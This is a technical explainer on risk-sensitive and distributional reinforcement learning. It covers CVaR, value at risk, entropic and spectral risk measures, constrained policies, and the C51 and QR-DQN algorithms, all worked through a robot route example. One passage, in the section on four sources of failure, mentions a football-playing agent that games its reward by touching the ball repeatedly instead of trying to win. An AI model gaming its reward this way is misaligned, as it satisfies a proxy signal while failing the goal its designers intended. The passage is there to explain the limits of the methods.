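# Distributional, risk-constrained and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

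## What standard reinforcement learning optimises and what it ignores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The program receives a numerical reward after each decision, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the average total reward, which can be high even if one run in twenty fails badly.

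Three families of methods change standard reinforcement learning. Distributional methods learn the probability distribution of the total reward that might follow a decision, rather than only its mean. Risk-constrained methods limit some measure of harm. Entropy-regularised methods keep the program's choices partly random, or close to those of a fixed reference policy.

### The standard problem

At each step the environment is in some state, such as a robot's position and speed. The policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in that state. The action and chance determine the reward and the next state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there, the problem is a Markov decision process.

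The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a faster policy scores slightly better. For a robot that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead.

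Because the environment and the policy can both be random, the return from a given state is random too. The value of the state is its mean. If V(s) stands for the value of state s under the best possible policy, then V satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the next states that chance might produce. The equation breaks a long problem into single steps, because the value of a state follows from the values of its successors. It also discards information. Each step passes back one averaged number, and the spread of the future returns drops out. (Distributional methods use a version of the equation that passes back the whole distribution.)

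Most training algorithms are based on this equation or on direct search over policies. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows each action, and after every step moves it towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters to raise the average return over sampled episodes. Actor-critic training combines the two. A critic learns to estimate returns, and the policy (the actor) shifts probability towards actions whose estimated return is above the average for that state.

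Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, a survey of linear programming for decision processes, notes that the standard problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it assigns one fixed action to each state. Such a policy needs no randomness or memory of earlier states. If the problem includes either a limit on harm or an aversion to risk, the optimal policy may need one or both.

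### Two routes

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes to the same place. Route A is short. With probability 0.95 the robot arrives quickly and the return is 10, and with probability 0.05 it collides with something and the return is −60. The mean return is therefore 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−60) = 6.5. Route B is long and always gives a return of 6.

Given enough experience, standard training always settles on A. Over 1,000 runs on A, the robot collects about 6,500 points and collides about 50 times. On B, it would collect 6,000 points. Training has worked as designed, and the critic correctly estimates the average return per run as 6.5, although no single run returns 6.5.

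A risk-neutral learner judges a policy by its average return alone, but people often choose differently. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 with a sure payment of 50. Most people take the sure payment, although the means are equal and a risk-neutral learner has no preference between them. In the robot's case, such a learner chooses the policy whose average return is half a point higher.

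That isn't always a mistake. If the collision only dents a bumper and −60 accurately reflects the damage, an operator with a thousand robots should choose route A, because the average return over many independent runs stays close to the mean. But if the collision might injure someone, few operators would accept 50 collisions for an extra 500 points.

### Where the three extensions act

Distributional methods train the critic to estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of just the mean. For route A, the critic learns a 5% chance of −60 and a 95% chance of 10. A robot that has this distribution but still picks the route with the highest mean will still take A. It will take B if it ranks the routes by a different rule, for example CVaR at 10%, which is the mean of the worst tenth of outcomes.

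Risk-constrained methods restrict which policies are allowed. They add a second signal, the cost, which here is 1 for each collision. The designer then sets a limit, say 0.01 expected collisions per run. Always taking A breaks the limit, with 0.05 expected collisions per run, while always taking B respects it but earns less return than the limit allows. The best allowed policy takes A in one run out of five, which exactly meets the limit (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01). Such mixtures are a general feature of constrained problems. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, under M constraints, some best policy is randomised but needs at most M more actions than a policy with one action per state. In practice, training often looks for the balance with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises while the policy exceeds the limit.

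Entropy-regularised methods add a bonus for spreading the policy's probability over several actions, and a weight called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. Soft actor-critic is a widely used example. For a single choice like the robot's, the best policy with this bonus takes each route with probability proportional to exp(mean return ÷ temperature). At temperature 1, that is 62% for A and 38% for B.

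| Rule | Runs on route A | Average return | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 100% | 6.5 | 5% |
| Highest CVaR at 10% | 0% | 6.0 | 0% |
| At most 0.01 expected collisions per run | 20% | 6.1 | 1% |
| Entropy bonus, temperature 1 | 62% | 6.3 (without the bonus) | 3.1% |

In the last row, the entropy bonus cut the collisions only because the dangerous route happened to have the higher mean. If route B had returned 7, a robot with standard training would have taken it every time and never collided, while the entropy bonus would have sent the robot down A in 38% of runs. A KL penalty has a similar limitation, because it discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy whether or not that reference policy is safe.

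### Changing the reward instead

A designer could keep the same algorithm and increase the penalty for collisions. Once a collision returns less than −70, the mean for A falls below 6 and standard training picks B. Often this is good enough. But a penalty only sets how much reward offsets a collision, and doesn't limit the collision probability. With a collision return of −390, standard training rejects route A whenever its collision probability exceeds 1%. If the return for a safe arrival on A rises from 10 to 100, standard training with the same penalty picks A at collision probabilities of up to 19%.

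*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines a more basic difficulty in detail. The reward hypothesis is Richard Sutton's claim that maximising expected cumulative reward can capture everything we mean by goals. The paper proves that, under its interpretation of the claim, the hypothesis holds exactly when the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice, and the fifth governs how preferences carry across time steps.

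Constrained goals can violate the axiom of independence, which requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z. When the robot drives on every run, the limit of 0.01 expected collisions per run rules out A, so B ranks above A. Now suppose the robot stays parked in nine runs out of ten, for a return of 0, and drives only in the tenth. Taking A on those drives causes 0.005 expected collisions per run, which is within the limit, and A ranks above B because its average return is 0.65 against 0.6. No reward function can reproduce this reversal if options are ranked by its expected value.

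A defender of the standard objective can reply that the reversal counts against the constraint, since a robot's choice of route arguably shouldn't depend on how often it stays parked. That reply is fair if someone invented the limit as shorthand for "collisions are bad". It is weaker if an outside party, such as a regulator, set the limit and the designer has to meet it as written.

A risk-averse agent may also need memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the objective subtracts more than 2 per unit of variance, the second plan is better, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it. A policy that depends only on the current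 state can't do this, and no ordinary reward makes memory necessary.

One remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) reports a proof that, for objectives based on expected utility, the policy needs only the current state, the reward accumulated so far and the accumulated discount. This makes the problem larger, since accumulated reward is continuous. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, still describe such problems as challenging, because the best policy may change over time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derived conditions for when a single reward that depends only on the present can express a risk-sensitive or multi-objective task, and found that it cannot express most such tasks.

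### Origins

Richard Bellman formulated decision processes in the 1950s, and the theory long focused on averages. In 1976, Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* still described the field's criteria as historically risk neutral. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz date the first risk-sensitive work to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), which maximised the "certain equivalent", the sure amount a decision maker would accept in exchange for the random return. Howard and Matheson defined this amount using an exponential function, which makes it close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance when risk aversion is mild. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of control methods, calls exponential utility the most common measure of risk in its field but warns that it may not match what a given user wants.

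Work on constrained decision processes dates from the same years. Kallenberg traces it to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book. Derman and Veinott's *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972) gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under constraints on how often the system visits each state and takes each action.

Entropy-regularised methods grew out of concerns other than accidents. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces the link between control and statistical inference from Rudolf Kalman in 1960 through later work by Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint and Ziebart. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) aimed to recover the goals behind demonstrated behaviour. Williams and Peng had added an entropy term to policy-gradient training in 1991 to keep the policy from becoming deterministic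 too early. As the 2018 tutorial explains, this term makes the policy more random in the states it visits, while the full maximum-entropy objective also steers the policy towards states where it can remain random.

### Four sources of failure

A trained robot may collide for any of four reasons, and a remedy for one can leave the others exactly as they were.

The first source is chance in the environment, or aleatoric uncertainty. Even if the robot's 5% estimate of the collision probability on route A is exact, it can still collide. Choosing a different route will reduce this risk, but collecting more data will not. The calculations so far cover only this source because they treat the probabilities as known.

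*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) defines reinforcement learning as the problem of learning to control an unknown system. Not knowing the system, called epistemic uncertainty, causes failures of its own. Suppose each run on route A has a 5% chance of collision and the robot has driven it 20 times. The probability that it has seen no collision is 0.95²⁰, about 36%. If it has seen none, a critic fitted to those runs estimates a return of 10. A distributional critic learns that A returns 10 with certainty, so a cautious rule applied to that distribution also picks A. A separate record of how little the robot knows would help. Murphy describes the standard Bayesian way to keep one for simple success-or-failure problems. If the robot starts by treating every collision probability as equally likely, it still estimates a 1 in 22 chance of collision after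 20 clean runs. More driving would reduce the uncertainty about the collision probability but would not make the route safer.

None of the three extensions can correct a wrong reward or cost signal, because each takes the signal as given. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives an extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly rather than try to win. Similarly, if the robot's bumper sensor registers only one collision in five, always taking route A produces a recorded cost of 0.01 per run. The policy meets its limit according to the recorded cost but collides five times as often as the limit allows.

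Finally, conditions may differ from those in training. If a wet floor raises the collision probability on A to 15%, the mean return drops to −0.5, but a policy trained on dry floors will still take A. Even a small shift matters in this example, because B has the higher mean return once the probability passes 5.7%. Murphy distinguishes generalising to new states within one environment from generalising across environments, and a policy can do the first but not the second. This problem can overlap with ignorance. If training included a few wet floors, the policy may simply have had too little data about them.

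A log of collisions looks much the same in all four cases, so distinguishing them takes extra measurements. If the collision rate matches the critic's prediction, the collisions are probably due to chance. If the rate exceeds the prediction under the same conditions as in training, the critic was trained on too little data or fitted it badly. Comparing the sensor's record with the actual dents tests whether the signal is accurate, and driving the robot on both dry and wet floors tests whether a change of conditions matters.

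## Choosing a measure of risk

A designer who wants a cautious policy first has to decide which feature of the outcomes to control. A robot choosing between two routes, for example, needs one score for each, even though a route can end in several ways with different probabilities. A risk measure turns a distribution of outcomes into such a score. The mean and the worst possible outcome are both examples. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) argues against relying on either extreme. A self-driving car with a good average outcome could still crash more often than its passengers would accept, and a car that had to rule out every possible crash would never drive.

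### Five measures between the extremes

The mean-variance criterion subtracts a penalty for spread from the mean return:

MV(G) = E[G] − κ · Var(G)

Route A has a variance of about 233 and route B has none, so B scores higher once κ exceeds about 0.002. However, variance penalises better-than-average outcomes as heavily as worse-than-average ones. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first has a lower cost under one disturbance and the same cost under the others. Yet its mean cost plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimising that sum picks the second.

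Value at risk is a quantile of the return:

VaR_τ(G) = the smallest z for which P(G ≤ z) ≥ τ

On route A, the return is −60 with a probability of only 5%, so the 10% quantile is 10. By this measure A ranks above B, and it would even if a collision returned −60,000. At any level up to 5%, value at risk for A is −60 and B ranks higher. The choice of route therefore depends on whether the designer set the level above or below the collision probability, which may not be known in advance. Value at risk makes more sense when failure is a yes-or-no matter. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, consider it particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a collision. A limit on value at risk then amounts to a limit on the probability of failure, which engineers call a chance constraint.

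CVaR averages all the quantiles up to the chosen level, so the size of the bad outcomes matters:

CVaR_τ(G) = (1/τ) · ∫ VaR_u(G) du, for u from 0 to τ

In the worst tenth of runs on route A, half end in a collision and return −60, and the other half return 10, so CVaR at 10% is 0.5 × (−60) + 0.5 × 10 = −25. Route B has a higher CVaR at every level below 87.5%. Majumdar and Pavone report that banking regulators on the Basel Committee also replaced value at risk with CVaR in their 2014 guidelines for market risk.

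The entropic risk measure is the certain equivalent that Howard and Matheson maximised in 1972:

Ent_β(G) = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βG)]

A larger β means more aversion to risk. With β = 0.01, A scores about 5.1 and B scores 6. With β = 0.1, A scores −30. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) approximates the score for small β as the mean minus β/2 times the variance. At β = 0.01, this gives 5.3 for A. It differs from 5.1 mainly because A's distribution is lopsided, which variance doesn't capture.

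An attraction of the entropic measure is that, without discounting, it obeys its own version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r − (1/β) · log E[exp(−β Q(s′, a′))]

Training can therefore still pass a single number back from each step to the one before. But the exponentials cause problems in practice. Granados and Pacheco trained critics on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with four coefficients. A critic that learned the exponential directly produced values that shrank almost to zero or grew by orders of magnitude, and reached an optimal policy with only one coefficient. A critic that worked with logarithms, with normalised and clipped updates, reached an optimal policy with all four.

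Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of CVaR at several levels:

Spec(G) = w₁ · CVaR_τ₁(G) + w₂ · CVaR_τ₂(G) + …

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and an integral can replace the sum. CVaR at 100% is the mean, so a spectral measure can give weight to both average performance and the worst runs. For example, half the mean plus half of CVaR at 10% gives A a score of −9.25.

| Measure | Route A | Route B | Higher score | Coherent |
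|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.5 | 6 | A | Yes |
| Mean-variance, κ = 0.01 | 4.2 | 6 | B | No |
| Value at risk at 10% | 10 | 6 | A | No |
| CVaR at 10% | −25 | 6 | B | Yes |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 5.1 | 6 | B | No |
| Spectral, half mean and half CVaR at 10% | −9.25 | 6 | B | Yes |

### What coherence requires

The last column of the table refers to a standard from finance. A measure is coherent if it meets four conditions, which for returns are:

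- Monotonicity: if X returns at least as much as Y whatever happens, X scores at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount to the return adds the same amount to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Superadditivity: two returns taken together score at least as high as the sum of their separate scores. (For costs the inequality is reversed, and the usual name is subadditivity.)

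Majumdar and Pavone motivate these conditions with an imaginary agency that certifies robots and requires a deposit to cover the damage each might do. For instance, if one robot would do costlier damage than another in every kind of weather, its deposit should be at least as large.

The mean-variance criterion violates monotonicity, as the two controllers showed, and value at risk violates superadditivity. One robot on route A has a value at risk of 10 at the 10% level, so three robots scored separately total 30. But if their collisions are independent, the chance of at least one collision is 14%, so the 10% quantile of the combined return is −40. An operator who checked the robots one at a time would badly underestimate the risk of the fleet. With CVaR, checking them separately overestimates the risk, since the separate scores total −75 and the fleet scores about −45.

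The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, as *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty* (2026) notes. With β = 0.001, A scores 6.4 and beats B. If an engineer multiplies all the rewards by 10 and leaves β unchanged, A scores 51 and B scores 60, so a change of units makes the robot switch routes. However, a loss ten times as large can be more than ten times as bad, for example if it bankrupts the operator, and no positively homogeneous measure can represent that.

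Majumdar and Pavone argue for two further conditions. Outcomes with the same distribution should get the same score. And if two costs always rise and fall together, combining them provides no diversification, so the score of their sum should equal the sum of their scores. The measures that satisfy all six conditions are exactly the spectral ones. They concede that the conditions on combining risks may not suit low-level control. A humanoid robot might be penalised separately for leaning and for looking away from its target, but it can't perform the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what their separate scores would mean.

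### CVaR as an optimisation and as a worst case

The definition of CVaR is awkward for training because it requires the quantiles first. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that replaces them with one extra number, t. Chow and colleagues use the version for costs, and Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, give the version for rewards:

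CVaR_τ(G) = max over t of { t − (1/τ) · E[max(t − G, 0)] }

The term max(t − G, 0) is the shortfall of the return below t. For route A at the 10% level:

- t = 0 gives 0 − 10 × (0.05 × 60) = −30
- t = 10 gives 10 − 10 × (0.05 × 70) = −25
- t = 20 gives 20 − 10 × (0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 10) = −115

The maximum is −25, reached at t = 10, and this value of t is also the value at risk. For any fixed t, the expression is an ordinary expectation, which a program can estimate from sampled runs. Training can therefore adjust the policy and t together. Because the extra term depends on the whole episode, Chow and colleagues also add the accumulated cost to the state.

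Estimating CVaR for a fixed policy is simpler. The program sorts the sampled returns and averages the worst ones. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, according to *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). The error can still be large. In a batch of 100 runs on route A, the estimate at 10% uses the ten worst runs, of which about five are collisions. The estimate is −4 if the batch contains two collisions and −46 if it contains eight. About a quarter of such batches are at least that far off.

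CVaR also has a dual form, which describes it as a mean under pessimistic probabilities:

CVaR_τ(G) = min over q of E_q[G], where no outcome's probability under q exceeds 1/τ times its original probability

CVaR at 10% is also the mean that results when an imaginary opponent changes the probabilities of the outcomes to do the most harm. The opponent may multiply any probability by up to ten, provided that the total remains 1, and so puts all the weight on the worst tenth of outcomes. On route A, this raises the collision probability from 5% to 50%, and the mean becomes −25. Majumdar and Pavone cite the general theorem that every coherent risk measure is the mean under the worst distribution in some fixed set, and that the measures differ only in the set.

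Granados and Pacheco describe the entropic measure in a related form, as an expectation under altered probabilities with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The opponent may choose any reweighting, but larger changes incur a larger penalty. With β = 0.01, the worst case for A raises the collision probability to 9.6%. The mean falls to 3.3 and the penalty adds back 1.8, giving the same 5.1 as before.

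The dual form shows that CVaR can also protect against wrong probabilities. If a wet floor triples the collision rate on route A, the new rate is still well within the tenfold allowance. But reweighting can't raise a probability of zero, so it can't help a robot whose first 20 runs happened to include no collision.

### Return or cost

A designer can apply any of these measures to the return or to a separate cost. Using the return is simpler, since there is only one signal to learn and the reward already determines how much each kind of trouble counts relative to the others. But the worst tenth of returns may have little to do with safety. If an episode with a blocked corridor also had a return of −60, CVaR would treat it exactly like a collision.

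A separate cost measures harm in its own units, so faster deliveries can't compensate for exceeding a limit on it. Chow and colleagues minimise one expected cost while limiting the CVaR of another. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile* (2025) also applies CVaR to a cost distribution, on the grounds that it can distinguish between events in the tail. That advantage disappears if a run can have at most one collision and every collision has a cost of 1. The mean of the worst tenth of costs is then ten times the collision probability, as long as that probability is below 10%. CVaR becomes informative when the costs vary in size, as repair bills do.

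### Steps, episodes and unknown dynamics

A risk measure can apply to whole episodes or to single steps, and the results can differ. Suppose two policies each run for ten steps, with a 10% chance of losing 1 point at each step. The first policy's losses are independent, while the second's occur together, so one episode in ten loses 10 points and the rest lose nothing. CVaR at 10% for a single step is −1 for both policies, but for whole episodes it is about −2.8 for the first and −10 for the second. It is therefore better to measure risk over whole episodes when the concern is accumulated harm.

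Lee and colleagues prefer a per-step version, which pools the rewards from all steps into one distribution and gives later steps less weight. They argue it is more sensitive to very low rewards that arrive late, because rewards from other steps can't offset them. A third option applies a risk measure at each step to the score of everything that follows. Majumdar and Pavone favour this version because it keeps later judgements consistent with earlier ones, but they admit the resulting number is hard to interpret.

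The designer must also decide which uncertainty to measure. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) averages over chance within each plausible model of the environment, then applies the risk measure across the models. Suppose the collision probability on route A is either 1% or 9%, with equal odds. The mean return is 9.3 if it is 1% and 3.7 if it is 9%, so CVaR at 10% across the models is 3.7. For the return of a single run, CVaR at 10% is still −25. A large operator uncertain about a whole fleet might care more about the 3.7, and a pedestrian about the −25.

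The choice of measure also affects how hard the problem is to solve. Benyamine and colleagues considered monotone measures that depend only on the distribution, and asked which satisfy a Bellman equation over the ordinary states when the dynamics are uncertain. Only the worst case and the best case always do, though the mean does too if the dynamics are redrawn at random at every step. CVaR and value at risk need something extra, such as a larger state.

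### Discounting also changes the attitude to risk

The discount factor affects caution as well as patience. The robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 multiplies a reward 45 steps away by about 0.1. If it plans now for a choice between the routes that far ahead, it compares a gamble between 1 and −6 on route A with a sure 0.6 on route B. Under the entropic measure with β = 0.01, the gamble is worth 0.64, so the robot plans to take route A. If the choice were immediate, the same measure would favour B. Shrinking a gamble by a factor of ten divides its mean by ten but its variance by a hundred, so the penalty for risk shrinks faster than the mean. CVaR is positively homogeneous, so it still favours B.

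Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, tested combinations of discounting and risk aversion on a small grid with six targets, each further away than the last. Apart from target 4, which pays a sure 20, each target pays one of two equally likely amounts. The authors compared exponential discounting at γ = 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). All six combinations led to different targets:

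| Objective | Exponential discounting | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Target 2 (70 or 0) | Target 1 (40 or 0) |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | Target 3 (40 or 10) | Target 5 (70 or 20) |
| Entropic, β = 1.5 | Target 4 (20 for certain) | Target 6 (40 or 30) |

Hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both cautious agents choose a more distant one. For a reward one step away, it reduces the weight from 0.8 to 0.5, but it hardly changes the weight of a reward eleven steps away, so a safe, distant reward becomes relatively more attractive.

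Moghimi and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of smooth objectives, decisions far enough in the future approach those of a risk-neutral agent. For the entropic measure, they showed that ignoring risk after a given step lowers the score by at most β · Δ² · D² / 8, where Δ is the range of the rewards and D is the sum of the remaining discount weights. With β = 0.01, rewards spanning 70 points and γ = 0.95, a robot could stop considering risk after step 100, ten seconds into the run, and its score at the start would fall by less than 0.1. CVaR has a different weakness over long runs, because once a policy has accumulated enough reward, later rewards can stop affecting the measure.

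Discounting future harm is hard to defend when physical safety is at stake. Chow and colleagues leave out discounting when they limit the probability of failure, because future threats are often as important as current ones. They can do this because they assume every episode ends within a fixed time. Moghimi and colleagues warn that in longer tasks, a discount factor close to 1 increases the variance of the updates and can make training unstable.

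## Learning the distribution of returns

To rank actions by CVaR or another measure of risk, a robot needs the probabilities of the different returns, which it has to learn from single steps of experience. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) note in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that the idea of tracking the whole distribution of returns is almost as old as the Bellman equation, but that earlier researchers had used it for particular purposes such as risk-sensitive control. Bellemare and his colleagues made it the basis of a general training algorithm, C51.

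### The distributional Bellman equation

For a fixed policy, the distributional Bellman equation has the same form as the ordinary one but leaves out the averaging:

G(s, a) =ᵈ R + γ · G(S′, A′)

The sign =ᵈ means the two sides have the same probability distribution. R is the random reward, S′ is the random next state, and A′ is the action the policy takes in S′.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for driving to the junction where routes A and B begin, its policy then takes each route half the time, and γ is 0.9. The possible returns at the junction are −60, 10 and 6. To get the returns one step earlier, we multiply each by γ and add the reward of −1, which gives −55, 8 and 4.4, with probabilities of 2.5%, 47.5% and 50%. The mean is 4.6, the same as the ordinary equation gives, but the estimate also includes the 2.5% chance of −55.

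Training starts from a guess at every distribution and applies the equation over and over, each time replacing the left side with the right. To say whether the guesses approach the truth, we need a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance compares them quantile by quantile:

W_p(X, Y) = ( ∫ |VaR_u(X) − VaR_u(Y)|^p du )^(1/p), for u from 0 to 1

With p = 1, this distance is the average gap between matching quantiles. The quantiles of routes A and B differ by 66 over the lowest 5% of levels and by 4 over the rest, so W₁ is 0.05 × 66 + 0.95 × 4 = 7.1, although the routes' means differ by only 0.5.

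Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the update is a contraction in this distance. If two sets of guesses are at most d apart in every state and action, they are at most γd apart after one update. Adding the same random reward to both guesses can't move them further apart, multiplying by γ shrinks every gap, and mixing over the next states can't produce a gap larger than the largest one. The true distributions satisfy the equation, so the update leaves them unchanged and brings every other guess closer to them. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 updates.

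Whether the update is a contraction depends on the choice of distance. Suppose one guess puts all its probability on a return of 0 and another puts all of it on a return of 10. After an update with no reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 0 and 9. The Wasserstein distance has fallen from 10 to 9, but the total variation distance, which measures how much probability the two distributions place on different outcomes, is still at its maximum. The update isn't a contraction in KL divergence either.

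### When the policy changes during training

In Q-learning the policy can change during learning, because each update assumes that the robot will take whichever next action currently has the highest estimated mean return. A small error in a mean can change which action is selected and so replace one return distribution with a completely different one.

Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always returns 0. The second returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, so it is the better choice, with a mean of 0.01. Suppose the critic is right about everything except the second action, which it estimates at 0.99 or −1.01. The Wasserstein error is 0.02, but the estimated mean is −0.01. The next update therefore selects the first action and assigns the preceding state a return of 0 with certainty. The correct distribution there is 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability,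 so the error has grown from 0.02 to 1.

The means still converge to their optimal values at the usual rate. The distributions approach those of optimal policies, but the optimal policy they approach may change with each update. If the two actions had equal means, some tie-breaking rules would make the estimated distribution alternate forever between a guaranteed return of 0 and an equal chance of 1 or −1. This wouldn't matter to a risk-neutral robot, which uses only the means, but a robot that judges risk by the spread would reach a different answer depending on when training stopped.

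### C51

An exact distribution can have infinitely many outcomes, so an algorithm has to approximate it. C51 uses 51 fixed returns, called atoms, and a neural network learns the probability of each one. In the original experiments on Atari video games, the atoms ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. Bellemare and colleagues built C51 from DQN, a program from 2015 that applies Q-learning with a neural network, by changing the network's output and its loss. One update has five steps:

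1. The program takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′.
2. A periodically refreshed copy of the network gives a distribution for each action in s′, and the algorithm selects the action with the highest mean.
3. The algorithm moves each atom z of that distribution to r + γz. If the result lies outside the range, it uses the nearest end of the range.
4. The moved atoms rarely coincide with the fixed ones, so the algorithm divides the probability of each between its two nearest fixed atoms, giving more to the closer one. This is the projection.
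5. Gradient descent brings the network's distribution for (s, a) closer to the projected one by reducing the cross-entropy, −Σ (target probability × log predicted probability).

A small example of the projection has atoms at 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Atom | Probability | Moves to | Adds to 0 | Adds to 5 | Adds to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
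| 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| New probability | | | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The first atom lands a fifth of the way from 0 to 5, so 0 keeps four fifths of its probability. The mean rises from 5.5 to 5.95, which is the correct value, 1 + 0.9 × 5.5. But the projection inflates the variance of the moved atoms from 9.9 to 11.8, because dividing probability between neighbours spreads it out. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, observed the same effect in a chain of six states, where the categorical method fitted the true distribution well but overestimated its variance.

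Part of the theory behind C51 came after the algorithm. The algorithm's original loss had no direct connection to the Wasserstein distance, in which the contraction holds. In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) connected the method to the Cramér distance, which is based on squared differences between cumulative probabilities. They also proved that versions that learn from samples converge.

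Minimising the Wasserstein distance directly gives the wrong answer when training uses small samples. Suppose the critic is trained to estimate a 5% collision probability from one run at a time. If its estimate is μ, the distance to a run with a collision is 1 − μ and the distance to a run without one is μ. The average, 0.05 × (1 − μ) + 0.95 × μ, is lowest at μ = 0, so the critic would learn that collisions never happen.

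C51's main weakness is its fixed range. With atoms from −10 to 10, a collision that returns −60 on route A counts as −10. The mean for A becomes 9 instead of 6.5, and CVaR at 10% becomes 0 instead of −25. Atoms from −60 to 60 would solve this, but they would be 2.4 apart instead of 0.4. Bellemare and colleagues saw an advantage in the fixed range because a designer can use it to treat all extreme returns as equivalent, but when the extreme returns come from accidents, a designer wants to tell them apart.

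### Quantile regression

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. The network outputs N returns for each action, each with probability 1/N. With N = 200, as in the Atari experiments, these returns estimate the quantiles at 0.25%, 0.75%, 1.25% and so on up to 99.75%. QR-DQN therefore needs neither a preset range of returns nor a projection onto fixed atoms.

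An asymmetric loss trains each quantile. Let θ be the current estimate of the τ quantile and u the difference between a sampled target and θ:

ρ_τ(u) = τ · u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) · |u| if u < 0

The paper's prose swaps the two weights, but its equation is correct. For the 10% quantile, a target above the estimate θ pushes it up with weight 0.1, and a target below pushes it down with weight 0.9. The pushes balance when a tenth of the targets lie below θ, because targets above are then nine times as common as targets below. In general, τ · P(target > θ) equals (1 − τ) · P(target < θ) when P(target < θ) = τ, which makes θ the τ quantile. Unlike the Wasserstein loss, this loss gives gradients that are correct on average from single samples.

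To build the targets, the algorithm picks the next action with the highest mean return and computes r + γθ′ for each of that action's 200 quantiles θ′. It then compares every target with every current estimate, making 40,000 comparisons for each transition. The version that scored best on Atari makes the loss quadratic for differences smaller than 1. This smooths the gradient, but the estimates no longer settle exactly at the quantiles.

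Dabney and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the Bellman update followed by this quantile approximation is a contraction in the Wasserstein distance that measures the largest gap between two distributions' matching quantiles. They tested the method on a small windy grid with two rooms, where random movements produced a return distribution with several peaks. After 10,000 episodes, 32 learned quantiles closely matched the distribution from 1,000 simulated runs.

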